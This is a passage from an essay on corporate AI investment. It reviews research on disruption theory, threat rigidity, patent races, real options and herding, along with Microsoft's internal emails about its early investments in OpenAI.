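This was a strict test, since a case could fail on one element and still resemble the theory in the others. Digitopoly called the reading of Christensen very literal. But the cases that failed the test matter to a manager deciding how much to spend. In some, no newcomer displaced the incumbents, so alarm about displacement was unjustified. In others, the incumbents lacked the ability to respond, as postal services did when email arrived, and a bigger budget would probably not have saved them.

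According to Tuck's *Deflating Disruption Theory*, corporate managers adopted Christensen's theory as a sort of gospel although few people had tested it. His fame gives managers another source of fear, because a chief executive who has never missed a platform shift can learn to dread one from a book.

By 2018, when J. P. Eggers and Francis Park reviewed the research for the *Academy of Management Annals*, the main question had become why some incumbents adapt and others do not. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*, followed 58 firms in six industries from 1990 to 2020. He chose firms because they led their industries in 1990, not because they later failed. But he chose the technologies in hindsight, including only those that had significantly affected their industries, so the sample leaves out expected platform shifts that never happened.

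Most of the 58 firms adapted cautiously and gradually, and most survived. Some hurried, especially where the new technology was changing how people used a product, and Birkinshaw describes their motive as "fear of missing out". Three of the six big film studios invested heavily in the internet in the 1990s. Disney bought the web company Starwave and 43% of Infoseek, an internet service provider, in 1998, and closed or sold the resulting business in 2001 at a loss of $800 million. Time Warner joined AOL in a $165 billion deal, and the two companies separated nine years later. In 1999, after Disney had made its investments, its chief executive, Michael Eisner, said the company was "hell-bent on not being in a railroad car as jets fly over us". He may have been justifying a decision already made.

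None of these early bets brought lasting benefits, although Disney learned some things it used later. Birkinshaw found no clear penalty for firms in the same industries that took a little longer.

Drug companies' early bets on biotechnology had mixed results. Eli Lilly bought the biotechnology firm Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it for $10 million ten years later. Roche bought control of Genentech for $2.1 billion in 1990, and Genentech developed Roche's three best-selling drugs of the 2010s. Other companies waited until biotechnology drugs were selling well and then paid far more, as Sanofi did when it bought Genzyme for $20 billion in 2010. But these later purchases were much less uncertain. Every large drug company in the study eventually moved into biotechnology.

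The internet was a real technological shift, but it proved much less dangerous to established banks than people had forecast. A 1996 article predicted that it would "tear apart banking as we now know it". The banks put their services online and continued to prosper, which Birkinshaw attributes largely to their banking licences. Managers can therefore correctly predict a platform shift but misjudge its effect on their company.

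### Gilbert's newspapers

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) is the closest field evidence on whether a sense of threat leads firms to spend more. Gilbert compared how eight American newspapers responded to the internet, using 62 interviews, 33 internal documents and 24 events that he observed himself. Once managers came to see online publishing as a threat to the existing business, spending rose by 200 to 400 percent, depending on the newspaper.

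The newspapers became less flexible at the same time. Authority over the websites moved to headquarters, staff ran fewer experiments, and attention stayed on the printed newspaper. Gilbert concluded that threat reduces resource rigidity but makes routine rigidity worse. The larger budget may have contributed, because senior managers watch expensive projects more closely and are likely to judge them by the standards they know.

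One of the eight newspapers, which sold nationally, was an exception because its managers saw the internet as an opportunity. The reason may have been commercial. Local papers depended on classified advertisements, which a website could carry more cheaply and make easier to search. A national paper had fewer of these to lose, and the internet could bring it readers outside its delivery area. Gilbert nevertheless held that a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient to release money, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. With only one such paper in his sample, he could learn little about the effects of a sense of opportunity.

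Gilbert measured how much newspapers' spending rose, not whether they spent too much. In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article, he and Joseph Bower warned that managers who see a threat to their core business tend to commit too much money too quickly, which would be overinvestment from the firm's own standpoint. Newspapers are a doubtful example because they had so much to lose. American papers earned nearly $20 billion from classified advertisements in 2000 and less than $5 billion in 2012. Saving even a small part of that income would have justified budgets much larger than the ones Gilbert saw. The papers lacked websites that did more than carry the print business online.

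Publishers also misjudged who would hurt them, as Google did when it bought Android. Microsoft alarmed them in 1997 by launching Sidewalk, a set of online city guides, but sold it two years later. Google and Craigslist, a small site for classified advertisements, did much more damage.

Henderson and Kaplan argue that routines change more slowly than budgets because employees learn over many years what their company rewards and come to trust it. In a new business, nobody yet knows what good work looks like, so managers return to their old measures. Kodak hired electronics specialists and sold its drug and chemical businesses to concentrate on imaging. It then spent three years on hybrid products such as the Photo CD, which stored film photographs on a disc, but observers widely judged the effort a failure. John White, an executive Kodak had brought in for its digital business, said its leaders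 wanted change but "didn't want to force the pain on the organization".

In *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, a follow-up study of one newspaper company, Gilbert found that a separate online unit could avoid part of the problem. Headquarters still saw the internet as a threat, while the unit treated it as an opportunity and behaved differently. Senior managers then had the harder job of running a company whose two parts disagreed about what the internet meant for it.

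### Threat rigidity and the taste for gambles

Gilbert took the idea that threat makes organisations inflexible from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, who proposed it in 1981. They argued that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in much the same way, by taking in less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and falling back on what they already do best. Their article reviewed other people's research and offered no new data. Much of its evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, as Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* points out.

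The original argument had qualifications that later writers often omit. Falling back on a familiar response can be right when change is gradual, but it becomes dangerous when the old lessons no longer apply. The theory also predicts that if a group blames its own failings for the threat or does not expect to win, control loosens rather than tightens, and people begin to disagree openly with their leaders.

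Threat rigidity seems to conflict with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and running an 80% risk of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average, 3,200 pounds, but 92% of people chose it. Many people will accept a bad bet if it gives them a chance of losing nothing. A manager who regards the decline of her company's main product as certain might approve an AI investment that is bad for the firm for the same reason. The newspapers Gilbert studied fit both theories, since their managers spent boldly but were conservative about how they used the money.

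Other tests give partial support. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* drew on both theories and found that threats affected firms' actions as predicted, while opportunities did not. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment to compare firms that an outside event had exposed to a threat with firms it had not, and found that the danger of losing knowledge could make a firm's research more rigid.

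Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow disagree. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, they describe carburettor makers threatened by a newer technology as rational, active and innovative. Part of the problem is that many researchers who invoke threat rigidity do not keep to the theory's assumptions, as DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of more than four decades of work. They also ask for clearer definitions of which threats cause rigidity.

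### A feared loss and a sense of control

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tested Gilbert's conclusions on German booksellers and European mobile phone companies and found cases that his account could not explain. To explain them, they divided threat into whether managers expect to gain or lose from a change and how much control they feel they have over it.

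Managers who feared a loss committed money only when they felt moderately in control, presumably because spending seems pointless to those who feel helpless and unnecessary to those who feel firmly in charge. Those who feared a loss and felt little control held money back, which could also make routines more rigid. Managers also committed money when they saw the prospect of a gain, at least when they thought the change especially important and felt strongly in control of it. This contradicts Gilbert's view that a sense of threat is necessary. FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in a register of replications, lists this as the only replication of his study and classifies the result as mixed.

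These findings suggest that fear should increase AI spending only at companies whose managers think they could lose but can still do something about it. That might describe a hyperscaler with plenty of cash and a competitor ahead of it, but not a small software company whose managers see no way to compete. More fear would not always increase spending, since managers who lost all sense of control would stop. Managers who are confident of a large gain may also spend as freely as frightened ones.

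Gilbert, König and their colleagues studied money and how organisations worked. None of these studies measured safety, and applying their results to AI is an inference. A newspaper website was a small expense for a business in danger of decline, whereas the companies building AI data centres are spending hundreds of billions of dollars while their main businesses are still growing. The shift of authority to headquarters could help or harm safety, because an anxious chief executive with more control might enforce tests that product teams would prefer to skip, or might overrule the people who test a model.

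### Money that stops at research

Companies can also spend on a new technology for years without trying to sell it. *Decoding the Adaptability–Rigidity Puzzle* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2015) compared how drug companies handled two inventions that emerged around the same time. The sample was 50 companies between 1989 and 2008, according to IESE Insight's *Unlocking innovation*. Monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins made to attach to a chosen target in the body, suited the companies' usual way of earning money because patients take them for years. The antibody drug Humira cost about $20,000 to $30,000 per patient per year. Gene therapy aims to correct a faulty gene, often with a single treatment, and nobody was sure how to price it. It also threatened sales of existing products, including $6.5 billion a year from proteins for people with haemophilia.

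The companies paid for research on both antibodies and gene therapy. Their in-house antibody research led them to start developing drugs, but their in-house gene therapy research did not. Gene therapy research by outside contractors did not either, because the companies' own managers still decided what happened next. One executive called gene therapy a "square peg round hole" for his firm. Acquisitions and alliances with start-ups and universities did lead to gene therapy development. Alliance partners shared in the decision, and companies that bought a start-up usually let its scientists and managers keep a say.

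Kapoor and Klueter attribute the difference to business models, but safety concerns may also have contributed. An 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, and several children in a French trial later developed leukaemia. If a drug company declined to go further after that, inertia was not necessarily the reason. But safety concerns do not easily explain why alliances and acquisitions went ahead, unless outside partners were more willing to accept the risk.

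The pattern is familiar in AI. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a hugely popular chatbot five years later. Microsoft entered the market through an alliance with OpenAI. If outside partners help an established company overcome internal objections, some of those objections may be sound. Kapoor and Klueter did not study whether that happened, because they recorded whether development began but not how safely it went.

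### Whether a remembered loss makes managers bold or cautious

The newspaper and bookselling studies concern threats that managers faced at the time. The claim about AI also requires that losses from long ago still influence how managers invest. Economists have good evidence that such experiences have lasting effects. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2011) used surveys of American households going back to 1960. People who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money into them.

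Malmendier and Nagel estimated how quickly the influence of old experiences fades. Their model weights each past return by the person's age at the time, raised to a power. With a power of 1.5, close to their estimates, a 58-year-old would give a return from 17 years ago about 60% as much weight as last year's. If memories of platform shifts faded at the same rate, which nobody has shown, an executive of that age would still feel the smartphone defeats of 2009 quite strongly.

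In *Looking in the Rearview Mirror* (2016), Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin found that chief executives who had previously worked at companies in financial distress went on to run companies that had less debt, held more cash and invested less than others. Because the distress had happened elsewhere, Dittmar and Duchin could better separate the effect of memory from the condition of the current company. A board that wants caution might still choose a cautious chief executive, so they studied changes of leadership to try to account for this. The effect was stronger at badly governed companies, presumably because a chief executive there has more freedom to follow personal instinct. If so, memory should matter most at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

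Eggers found a similar effect among makers of flat-panel displays, which had to choose between plasma and liquid-crystal screens before anyone knew which would win. In *Falling Flat* (2012), he reported that backing the losing technology tended to hold back a firm's later investment. His 2014 study of the industry found that mistakes could also have benefits, because firms that switched technologies took some useful experience with them.

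The severity of a past setback may affect how much risk a company takes afterward. Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau studied chief executives who had lived through fatal natural disasters as children. They reported in 2017 that those who had seen disasters without extreme consequences ran companies that took more risk, while those who had seen the worst disasters ran more cautious ones. A company that came through a missed platform shift in good health, as Microsoft did, might similarly become bolder than one that barely survived. The comparison is only suggestive, because a childhood earthquake is very different from a failed phone business.

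Most of this evidence links remembered loss to caution, but the losses in the financial and display studies came from taking risks. Shareholders lost money on shares they had bought, and display makers lost money by backing plasma. Executives who regret missing smartphones lost by failing to act in time. If people simply avoid repeating whatever hurt them, remembering a missed investment should make them bold, just as remembering a bad one should make them cautious. The evidence may therefore not count against the claim about AI.

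Studies of missed opportunities cast some doubt on even that. Orit Tykocinski, Thane Pittman and Erin Tuttle (1995) found that people who had missed a large discount were less likely to take a smaller one on the same thing, although it was still a good deal. They called this effect inaction inertia. Michal Strahilevitz, Terrance Odean and Brad Barber (2011) found that private investors were reluctant to buy back shares that had risen since they sold them. In both studies the second chance was worse than the first, which would have reminded people of their mistake. A new platform shift lets a company start again on roughly equal terms, so these findings apply better to a company that has already fallen behind in AI and must now pay more to catch up.

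The memory of moving too early can also make companies slow, as it did the film studios. After the dot-com crash of 2000, according to Birkinshaw, the studios were chastened by their early failures online and mostly went back to making films. Only News Corporation made another major online investment in the next few years, and that investment failed too. Netflix began streaming in 2007, but Disney did not launch its own full streaming service, Disney+, until 2019.

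Not all firms become this cautious after a loss. Knight Ridder, an American newspaper group, lost about $50 million on Viewtron, a home information service it closed in 1986, but its *San Jose Mercury News* was still one of the first American papers to go online, in 1993. Microsoft's history in phones could support either caution or quick investment, since the company started slowly and then made an expensive late purchase.

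## Economic models of investing early

A company that had never missed a platform shift could still have good reasons to spend early on AI or to wait. Economists have studied this choice since the 1960s, mostly with models of firms competing for a patent. In most of these models, the firms know the odds and care only about profit, so they are a useful standard for judging the decisions of frightened managers. Some behaviour that looks like panic is what these firms would choose too.

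### What an incumbent gains and loses

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may be slow to innovate. Suppose a company's existing product will earn $100 billion over its remaining life, and a better product would earn $130 billion but make the old one obsolete. The company would gain only $30 billion by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $130 billion. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

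The effect is less certain if the two products can sell side by side. Moresi and Schwartz (2023) note in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* that a monopolist can have more reason than a newcomer to add a product that suits different tastes, but not to add one that is simply better than the old product. For Google, a chatbot that writes essays is closer to an addition, while one that answers questions people used to type into a search box is closer to a replacement.

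Arrow also assumed that no newcomer could take the monopolist's market, as Richard Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption. They treated research as an auction in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win the patent. Suppose a newcomer that won the patent would compete with the incumbent's old product, earning $50 billion and leaving the incumbent with $40 billion. The newcomer would then pay up to $50 billion for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to $90 billion, the difference between the $130 billion it would earn by keeping its monopoly and the $40 billion it would earn by sharing the market. The incumbent outbids the newcomer because a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together, and it might buy the patent even if it had no plans to use it.

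This is the best economic case for heavy early spending by an incumbent, but it needs conditions that AI mostly lacks. One is that the patent must be the only way into the market. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) analyzes the case of several patents, any one of which would let the newcomer in. With two such patents, the incumbent in the example would have to pay $50 billion for each, or $100 billion to protect $90 billion. An incumbent that wanted to keep chatbots out of its market would have had to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese labs.

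The argument also changes if the winner can sell the technology afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that in that case an incumbent has no reason to outspend a rival that is better at research, since the two can make a deal after the race. Vickers thought that competition law would usually prevent a deal that preserved a monopoly. But Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI suggests that an incumbent can sometimes buy access to a technology without winning the race to develop it.

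In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, research spending improves a firm's chance of success but does not guarantee it. She found that if the invention would completely displace the old product, the incumbent spends less than the challenger and is less likely to win. Both firms compete for the same prize, but the incumbent keeps earning from its old product until one of them succeeds. If it spends a little less on research, it is less likely to win, but it can expect those earnings to last longer.

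Reinganum's result does not cover every kind of invention. Richard Gilbert notes that when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent facing uncertain research may spend more than twice as much as a newcomer. Vickers pointed out that Reinganum's firms choose at the same time, whereas the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's auction in effect commits before its rival. He concluded that both uncertainty and the order of moves affect who spends more.

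The replacement effect also weakens when a rival is likely to succeed soon, because the incumbent will then lose its old profits whatever it does. This complicates one of the tests for inherited fear. A calm incumbent that had been protecting its old business would probably also increase spending sharply once a rival's launch, such as the release of ChatGPT, made that business impossible to protect.

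### The value of waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows what a company gives up by investing at once. Its example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price rises, and that plan is worth $386 today. The $86 difference is the option value of waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of seeing the new price first, and the firm should build immediately.

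Pindyck names competition as an exception, and his example can be extended to include it. Suppose a rival might take the whole market during the year, but only if the firm has not yet built. If the chance of this is 10%, waiting is still better, since 90% of $386 is about $348. Above roughly 22%, building now is better. A manager who estimates a 10% risk as 40% because they remember losing a market to Android will build too soon, which costs the firm about $48 in expected value.

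*Investment under Uncertainty*, the 1994 textbook by Dixit and Pindyck, made this way of thinking about investment standard. It also explains that a firm may have reason to invest early even without rivals, because some investments reveal information that the firm cannot get by waiting. Mason and Weeds (2009) mention this reason too in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*. An AI lab, for instance, may have to train a larger model to find out what that model can do. This justifies an investment large enough to learn from, which may be much smaller than a full commitment.

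### How rivals erode it

Preemption means acting early to get ahead of a rival, even when waiting would otherwise be better. Suppose two firms would each do best to adopt a technology in 2030 if they had no competitor. A firm that expects its rival to adopt in 2030 will adopt in 2029, and a rival that foresees this will choose 2028. The firms stop moving the date forward when adopting first costs so much that the leader earns no more than the follower, so a company can be right to hurry even if it earns no more than its rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) proved in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption equalises two firms' profits in this way, although the result does not generally hold for more than two firms.

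Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can adopt late, as they would prefer, if the gain from adopting first is small enough. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) develops a version of this for research. Two firms can each pay for a project that may produce a discovery at any time, while the value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably. The firm that starts first gains an advantage, but it also makes waiting less valuable for its rival, which then joins sooner. Each firm may therefore hold back to avoid starting a race, and both may wait longer than a firm with no competitor would.

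The same conditions also allow an early race, in which one firm invests only because it fears that the other is about to. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" and considers it somewhat irrational, since both firms would do better by waiting. Whether they wait or race depends on what each expects of the other. Weeds did not study memories of past platform shifts, but they could have a large effect on these expectations. If every technology company knows that its rivals remember the shift to smartphones and have resolved never to be late again, each has reason to expect the others to move early, and so to move first itself.

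Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. Google may have waited to avoid a race, because of the replacement effect, or out of concern about what the chatbot might say.

Competition may justify large investments in AI today despite uncertainty about future profits. For a firm without competitors, greater uncertainty is more reason to wait, and the return it should demand before investing rises without limit. Mason and Weeds found that this return has a limit when a firm has to invest ahead of a rival, and that in some cases greater uncertainty leads the firm to invest earlier.

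All of this assumes that being first brings an advantage. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes earlier models in which an arbitrarily small lead was enough to keep a rival out. This holds only if the follower cannot overtake. Richard Gilbert explains that when discovery is uncertain, the follower can sometimes jump ahead, and it may spend more than a leader that is relying on past work. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini found that a firm that enters later with a better product can earn more than the pioneer. Google and Samsung succeeded in smartphones by improving on or copying earlier products, so even the history that executives fear repeating only partly supports moving early.

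### A two-firm game

The table shows an invented game in which two companies each decide whether to build AI data centres. The figures are changes in value from today, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not build** | Firm 0, rival 0 | Firm −30, rival +40 |
| **Firm builds** | Firm +40, rival −30 | Firm −10, rival −10 |

Each firm does better by building, by 40 if its rival stays out and by 20 if its rival builds. Both firms therefore build, as in the earlier data-centre example, and end up worse off than if neither had.

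The companies' combined payoff would be highest if only one built. That company would gain 40 and could pay the other company 30 in compensation, leaving 10 to share. Competition law would probably forbid such an agreement, and each company might want to be the builder.

Now suppose the firm loses 5 instead of 30 if it stays out while its rival builds. Building would lose it 10, so it should stay out. Its better choice changes when the loss from staying out passes 10, the loss from building.

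A manager's memory of smartphones affects her decision only if it moves her estimate of the loss from one side of 10 to the other. If the true loss is 5 and both managers believe it is 30, both build and each firm loses 10. Each would have lost only 5 by staying out while the other built, so each overinvests from its own standpoint. If the true loss is 30, the same spending is sensible for each firm, though still wasteful for the two together. A memory that made a manager fear a loss of 50 when the true loss was 20 would not change her decision, because the firm should build in either case. A manager who underestimates the loss, thinking it is 5 when it is 30, may stay out and lose 20 more than she had to.

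A company that thinks of AI as another smartphone market will arrive at a larger loss than one that compares it to cloud computing.

Even in this game, a firm can have reasons other than fear to build. With a true loss of 5, the firm should stay out only if it is at least 89% sure that the rival will build. Below that, the chance of gaining 40 in an empty market outweighs the risk of losing 10 in a crowded one. Two managers with accurate memories could therefore both build, each hoping the other would not.

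The size of the feared loss also determines whether a public commitment deters a rival. A company that convincingly announces its data centres first can persuade its rival to stay out if the loss is 5, but not if both companies believe it is 30. Large spending plans may therefore fail to discourage the rivals that most fear being left behind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the possibility that building faster could cause a disaster that ruins both companies, which changes the calculation again.

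The game treats building as a yes-or-no decision, but companies also choose how much to spend. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, offers an explanation for why that spending can seem limitless. If each improvement in an AI model is worth more than the last, a firm may keep investing until it can't borrow any more. Part of its return may also come from outdoing competitors, which is a gain for the firm but not for society. Firms then spend more than is best for society, even when each acts sensibly. Kuhle built this economic model for education and extended it to AI by analogy. It depends on steeply rising returns to better AI models, which would be hard to sustain if Evans is right that the leading ones are nearly interchangeable.

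### When firms err or follow one another

Some accounts of excessive investment drop the assumption that managers weigh the odds correctly and care only about the firm's profit. One is based on minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951 for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. For each option, a manager works out the maximum regret, which is the most that option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. She then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

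In the earlier example, a manager can spend $15 billion to avoid losing $50 billion if a predicted platform shift is real. If she spends the money and the shift never comes, she regrets $15 billion. If she waits and it does come, she regrets $35 billion, the loss minus the cost of preventing it. Under the rule, she should spend whether the chance of a real shift is one in two or one in a hundred, even though at one in a hundred the investment saves only $0.5 billion on average.

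Minimax regret also favours building in the two-firm game, even when the true loss from being left out is only 5. Building in a crowded market costs 5 more than staying out, while staying out of an empty market forgoes a gain of 40. A manager who follows the rule can therefore overspend without exaggerating the loss from being left out. The rule is easier to defend when nobody can estimate the odds, which may be the case for some of the larger claims about AI. It is a poor rule for a company with useful forecasts, because following it means ignoring them.

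Managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990) modelled two managers who invest one after the other. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are able. Able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while the others receive noise, so employers take agreement as a sign of ability. The second manager may therefore copy the first even when her own information favours the opposite choice, because a mistake hurts her reputation less if the first manager made it too.

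Copying other managers to protect one's reputation can produce too little investment as easily as too much. If the first manager stays out, the second may stay out as well. This motive also depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, agreement would be weaker evidence of ability and the reason to copy would disappear. Executives who read the same forecasts and talk to the same suppliers may well make similar mistakes about AI. But a company may follow its rivals because it believes they know something it does not, rather than to protect anyone's reputation.

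Other firms overinvest because they pay too little attention to their competitors. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) ran an experiment in which people decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and the other entrants lost $10 each. Ranking depended on chance in some rounds and on a test of skill or knowledge in others. More people entered when they thought that skill would count. Excess entry was greatest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would count, because they did not consider that the other volunteers also thought they were good. Many expected entrants as a group to lose money but expected to do well themselves. An AI company can likewise know that all its rivals are building and still expect to do well.

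Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson (2015) found a related mistake in dry bulk shipping, which carries goods such as coal and grain. Shipowners bought and ordered more ships when earnings were high. New ships took a year and a half or more to arrive, and by then competitors' orders were arriving too. Poor returns followed periods of high earnings and heavy investment. Greenwood and Hanson concluded that owners expected strong demand to last longer than it did and underestimated how much competitors would build in response.

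Shipping is better evidence than a laboratory game because the shipowners were professionals risking large sums. As with data centres, there is also a delay between ordering a ship and using it. But ships of the same type are largely interchangeable, whereas a company may hope that its AI models will be better than everyone else's. The owners also didn't need a fear of missing out to invest, because they saw high profits and expected them to continue.

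### What to look for in the records

These accounts make different predictions about who spends and when.

| Account | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Replacement effect | Companies with the most profit to lose hold back until a rival seems likely to succeed anyway |
| Blocking a newcomer | A dominant company outspends newcomers, but gives up if there are many ways into its market |
| Preemption | Companies invest before demand is clear and slow down once being first no longer brings an advantage |
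| Exaggerated loss | Companies that lost an earlier shift spend more than equally exposed ones, even where AI suppliers are easy to replace |
| Minimax regret | Spending responds to the worst possible outcome and hardly at all to changes in the odds |
| Reputational copying | Hired managers follow their peers, while founders who cannot lose their jobs depart from them more freely |
| Neglect of competitors | Spending follows current profits, and plans leave out much of the capacity that rivals are building |

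Preemption and reputational copying can both make companies announce large budgets at about the same time. A company trying to preempt its rivals wants to be ahead of them and would be glad if they cut back. A manager protecting her reputation is content to be in the middle and would become nervous about her own budget if others cut theirs. Companies' responses to a competitor's spending cut should therefore distinguish the two motives better than their responses to an increase.

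A company's internal forecasts could show whether it is investing early to preempt competitors or because it neglects them. A company trying to preempt its competitors will have estimated what they plan to build, while one that neglects them will have forecast prices as though its own data centres were almost the only new ones.

Meta is a useful test of reputational copying. Zuckerberg controls the company, so he has little reason to worry about how other employers see him and should be less inclined than Nadella to copy his peers. If Meta still matches its rivals' budgets, one of the other explanations is more likely.

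## What AI executives wrote, testified and said

Two lawsuits have made public some of what Microsoft's leaders wrote about AI before they knew how their decisions would turn out. One was the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. The other was *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the organisation's nonprofit mission, and accused Microsoft of helping them. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The evidence on AI spending at Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple comes mostly from public remarks.

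### Which statements to trust

Private emails written before a decision are the best evidence of motive, but a manager who wants money from the chief executive may exaggerate a danger to get it, and lawyers choose which emails the court sees. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents for its account of Microsoft and OpenAI, described the exhibits in Musk's suit as a partial record selected to support his claims.

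Witnesses who lie under oath commit a crime, and opposing lawyers can confront them with old emails. But witnesses know how events turned out and often have a stake in the verdict. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in May 2025 that because of AI "you may not need an iPhone 10 years from now". The court was deciding what Google had to change after losing its search case. Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 for default placement, and Apple was more likely to keep that income if the judge believed AI was already giving Google serious competition.

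Press reports of internal meetings are less reliable, because they depend on what someone chose to leak. Leaders of large companies also know that their speeches to staff tend to leak.

Earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts, have exact transcripts, and securities law forbids executives from misleading investors. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes a lawsuit in which shareholders allege that Microsoft's leaders praised its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company fell behind other developers. But a general opinion about which risk is greater is very hard to prove false. Interviews are the weakest evidence because the speaker chooses the audience and risks little by exaggerating.

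### Microsoft's doubts and its alarm

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Microsoft was chasing Amazon in cloud computing at the time. Within hours, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wrote to his team, "Did we get called to participate?" He remarked that Amazon seemed to have "sneaked in there".

Microsoft won OpenAI's business from Amazon the next year with an offer of cheap computing. In 2017 OpenAI asked for much more to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a senior executive in Microsoft's cloud business, told Nadella that the publicity would help but that he would not "take a complete bath to do it". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google for the project.

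In emails from January 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Microsoft publicly, but he was not sure that its goodwill was worth the price. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) also emphasised Microsoft's wish to keep OpenAI away from Amazon.

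These doubts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the memory of a missed platform shift drives AI spending. Microsoft had written off its purchase of Nokia's phone business only two and a half years earlier, so if that memory were enough, Microsoft should have spent heavily on AI then. Instead, its executives treated OpenAI as an expensive customer with some advertising value. Nadella testified in 2026 that by 2018 the bills had grown too large for Microsoft to count as marketing, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*.

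Scott changed his mind the following year. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a June 2019 email to Nadella and Gates, he admitted that he had been wrong to be dismissive while the leading labs competed at games. He began to take the labs seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

Scott's example was BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Microsoft had the design but took about six months to train the larger version because its computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on bigger models. Scott could see the results in search, where Google had just gained ten percentage points on a measure of how well search engines answer questions. He wrote that he had become "very, very worried" and that Microsoft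 was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

Nadella replied the same day and copied Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He wrote that Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this". In July, Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

This exchange is good evidence that a sense of threat led Microsoft to spend, but poor evidence that the memory of earlier platform shifts created that sense. Microsoft had the same history in January 2018, when Scott was unenthusiastic. By June 2019, it had struggled to copy a competitor's model. Scott had also joined Microsoft only in 2017, after its phone business had failed. The public copy of his email is heavily redacted, but in the remaining passages he compares Microsoft with the Google of 2019 and mentions no earlier platform shift.

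The email became public through the case against Google, as Confino reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024). Google's lawyers had entered it as a defence exhibit, presumably to help argue that Bing was weak because of a lack of investment, not because of Google's default agreements.

People who did remember the defeat in phones disagreed about what to do. That same year, Gates called losing to Android his greatest mistake. Nadella said in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial, that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. But Scott had warned that money alone would not quickly fix Microsoft's own efforts. Its deep learning teams were small, and even with more resources they would have to learn to work at a larger scale. Microsoft had faced the same difficulty in search, and investing in a partner was a way to avoid facing it again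 in AI.

Hood was thinking about profit. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn, but she observed that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it cloud computing than from the investment.

### IBM and the fear of dependence

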